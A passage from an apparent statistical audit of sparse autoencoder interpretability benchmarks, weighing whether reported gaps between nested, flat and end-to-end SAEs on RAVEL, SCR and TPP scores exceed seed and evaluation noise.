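where Δ is the change to the activation and g is the gradient of the model's output with respect to it. On four models, this predicted correctly whether deleting a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases with some effect. Predictions from a linear probe were right in 17–35%. The probe's figure is below chance partly because it read only the last token. It often predicted no change for latents active elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues counted that as wrong. The gradient estimate also has limits. When they steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation, it was off by more than half for most latents.

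This matters more for SCR and TPP than for SAEBench's RAVEL test. SCR and TPP use linear probes both to choose latents and to measure the result, whereas the RAVEL test's mask is trained on the model's answers.

### The published differences between losses

The thresholds are easiest to apply to the five-seed runs of Vafaii and colleagues. With a standard deviation of 0.005 between seeds, the threshold for a difference between two groups of five runs is about 0.007.

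| Difference in RAVEL disentangle score | Size | Larger than 0.007? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested minus flat, 16,000 latents | +0.002 | No |
| Nested minus flat, 65,000 latents, best L0 for each | −0.008 | Barely |
| Nested minus flat, 65,000 latents, both with an L0 of 400 | −0.003 | No |
| Nested minus flat, 131,000 latents, best L0 for each | −0.012 | Yes |
| Nested minus flat, 524,000 latents, best L0 for each | −0.005 | No |
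| BeFOND minus flat, 524,000 latents | +0.079 | Yes |

Only two differences between nested and flat SAEs pass, and both favour the flat SAEs, which had more active latents in each case. BeFOND's gain is far larger than any plausible noise, but the training loss alone is unlikely to explain it.

The advantage of nested dictionaries on RAVEL in SAEBench is harder to assess because Karvonen and colleagues give no figures for it. If they trained each combination once, a lead of less than about 0.02 at any single L0 could be due to the training seed.

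The reported SCR gain of 30–40% would be about 0.08 to 0.11 if the flat SAE scored 0.263, as the Gemma Scope one did. This is well above the evaluation threshold of 0.031 and probably exceeds the variation between training runs too. In the twelve nested SAEs, the variance in SCR with 20 latents was four times as large between seeds as between snapshots. If the standard deviation is about 0.008 between snapshots, it is about 0.016 between seeds, and two single runs need to differ by 0.063 for the gap to exceed this variation. The nested SAEs therefore very likely do score higher on SCR, but the audit leaves it doubtful that they are better by the same margin. The TPP lead with 20 deleted latents can't be relied on at all.

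The evidence against full end-to-end training is also weaker. Karvonen found it worse on four scores, but TPP adds almost no evidence and SCR adds little. The other two are RAVEL and absorption, and the audit didn't test absorption. The slight drops in SCR and TPP after a brief end-to-end phase are probably too small to count as evidence. The substantial rise in RAVEL scores when Karvonen fine-tuned ReLU SAEs is more likely to be real than the smaller changes in TopK SAEs.

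In Chaudhary and Geiger's experiment on GPT-2 small, the end-to-end dictionaries fell short by far more than any threshold here. But poor mask training probably lowered their scores, and repeating the evaluation can't average that out.
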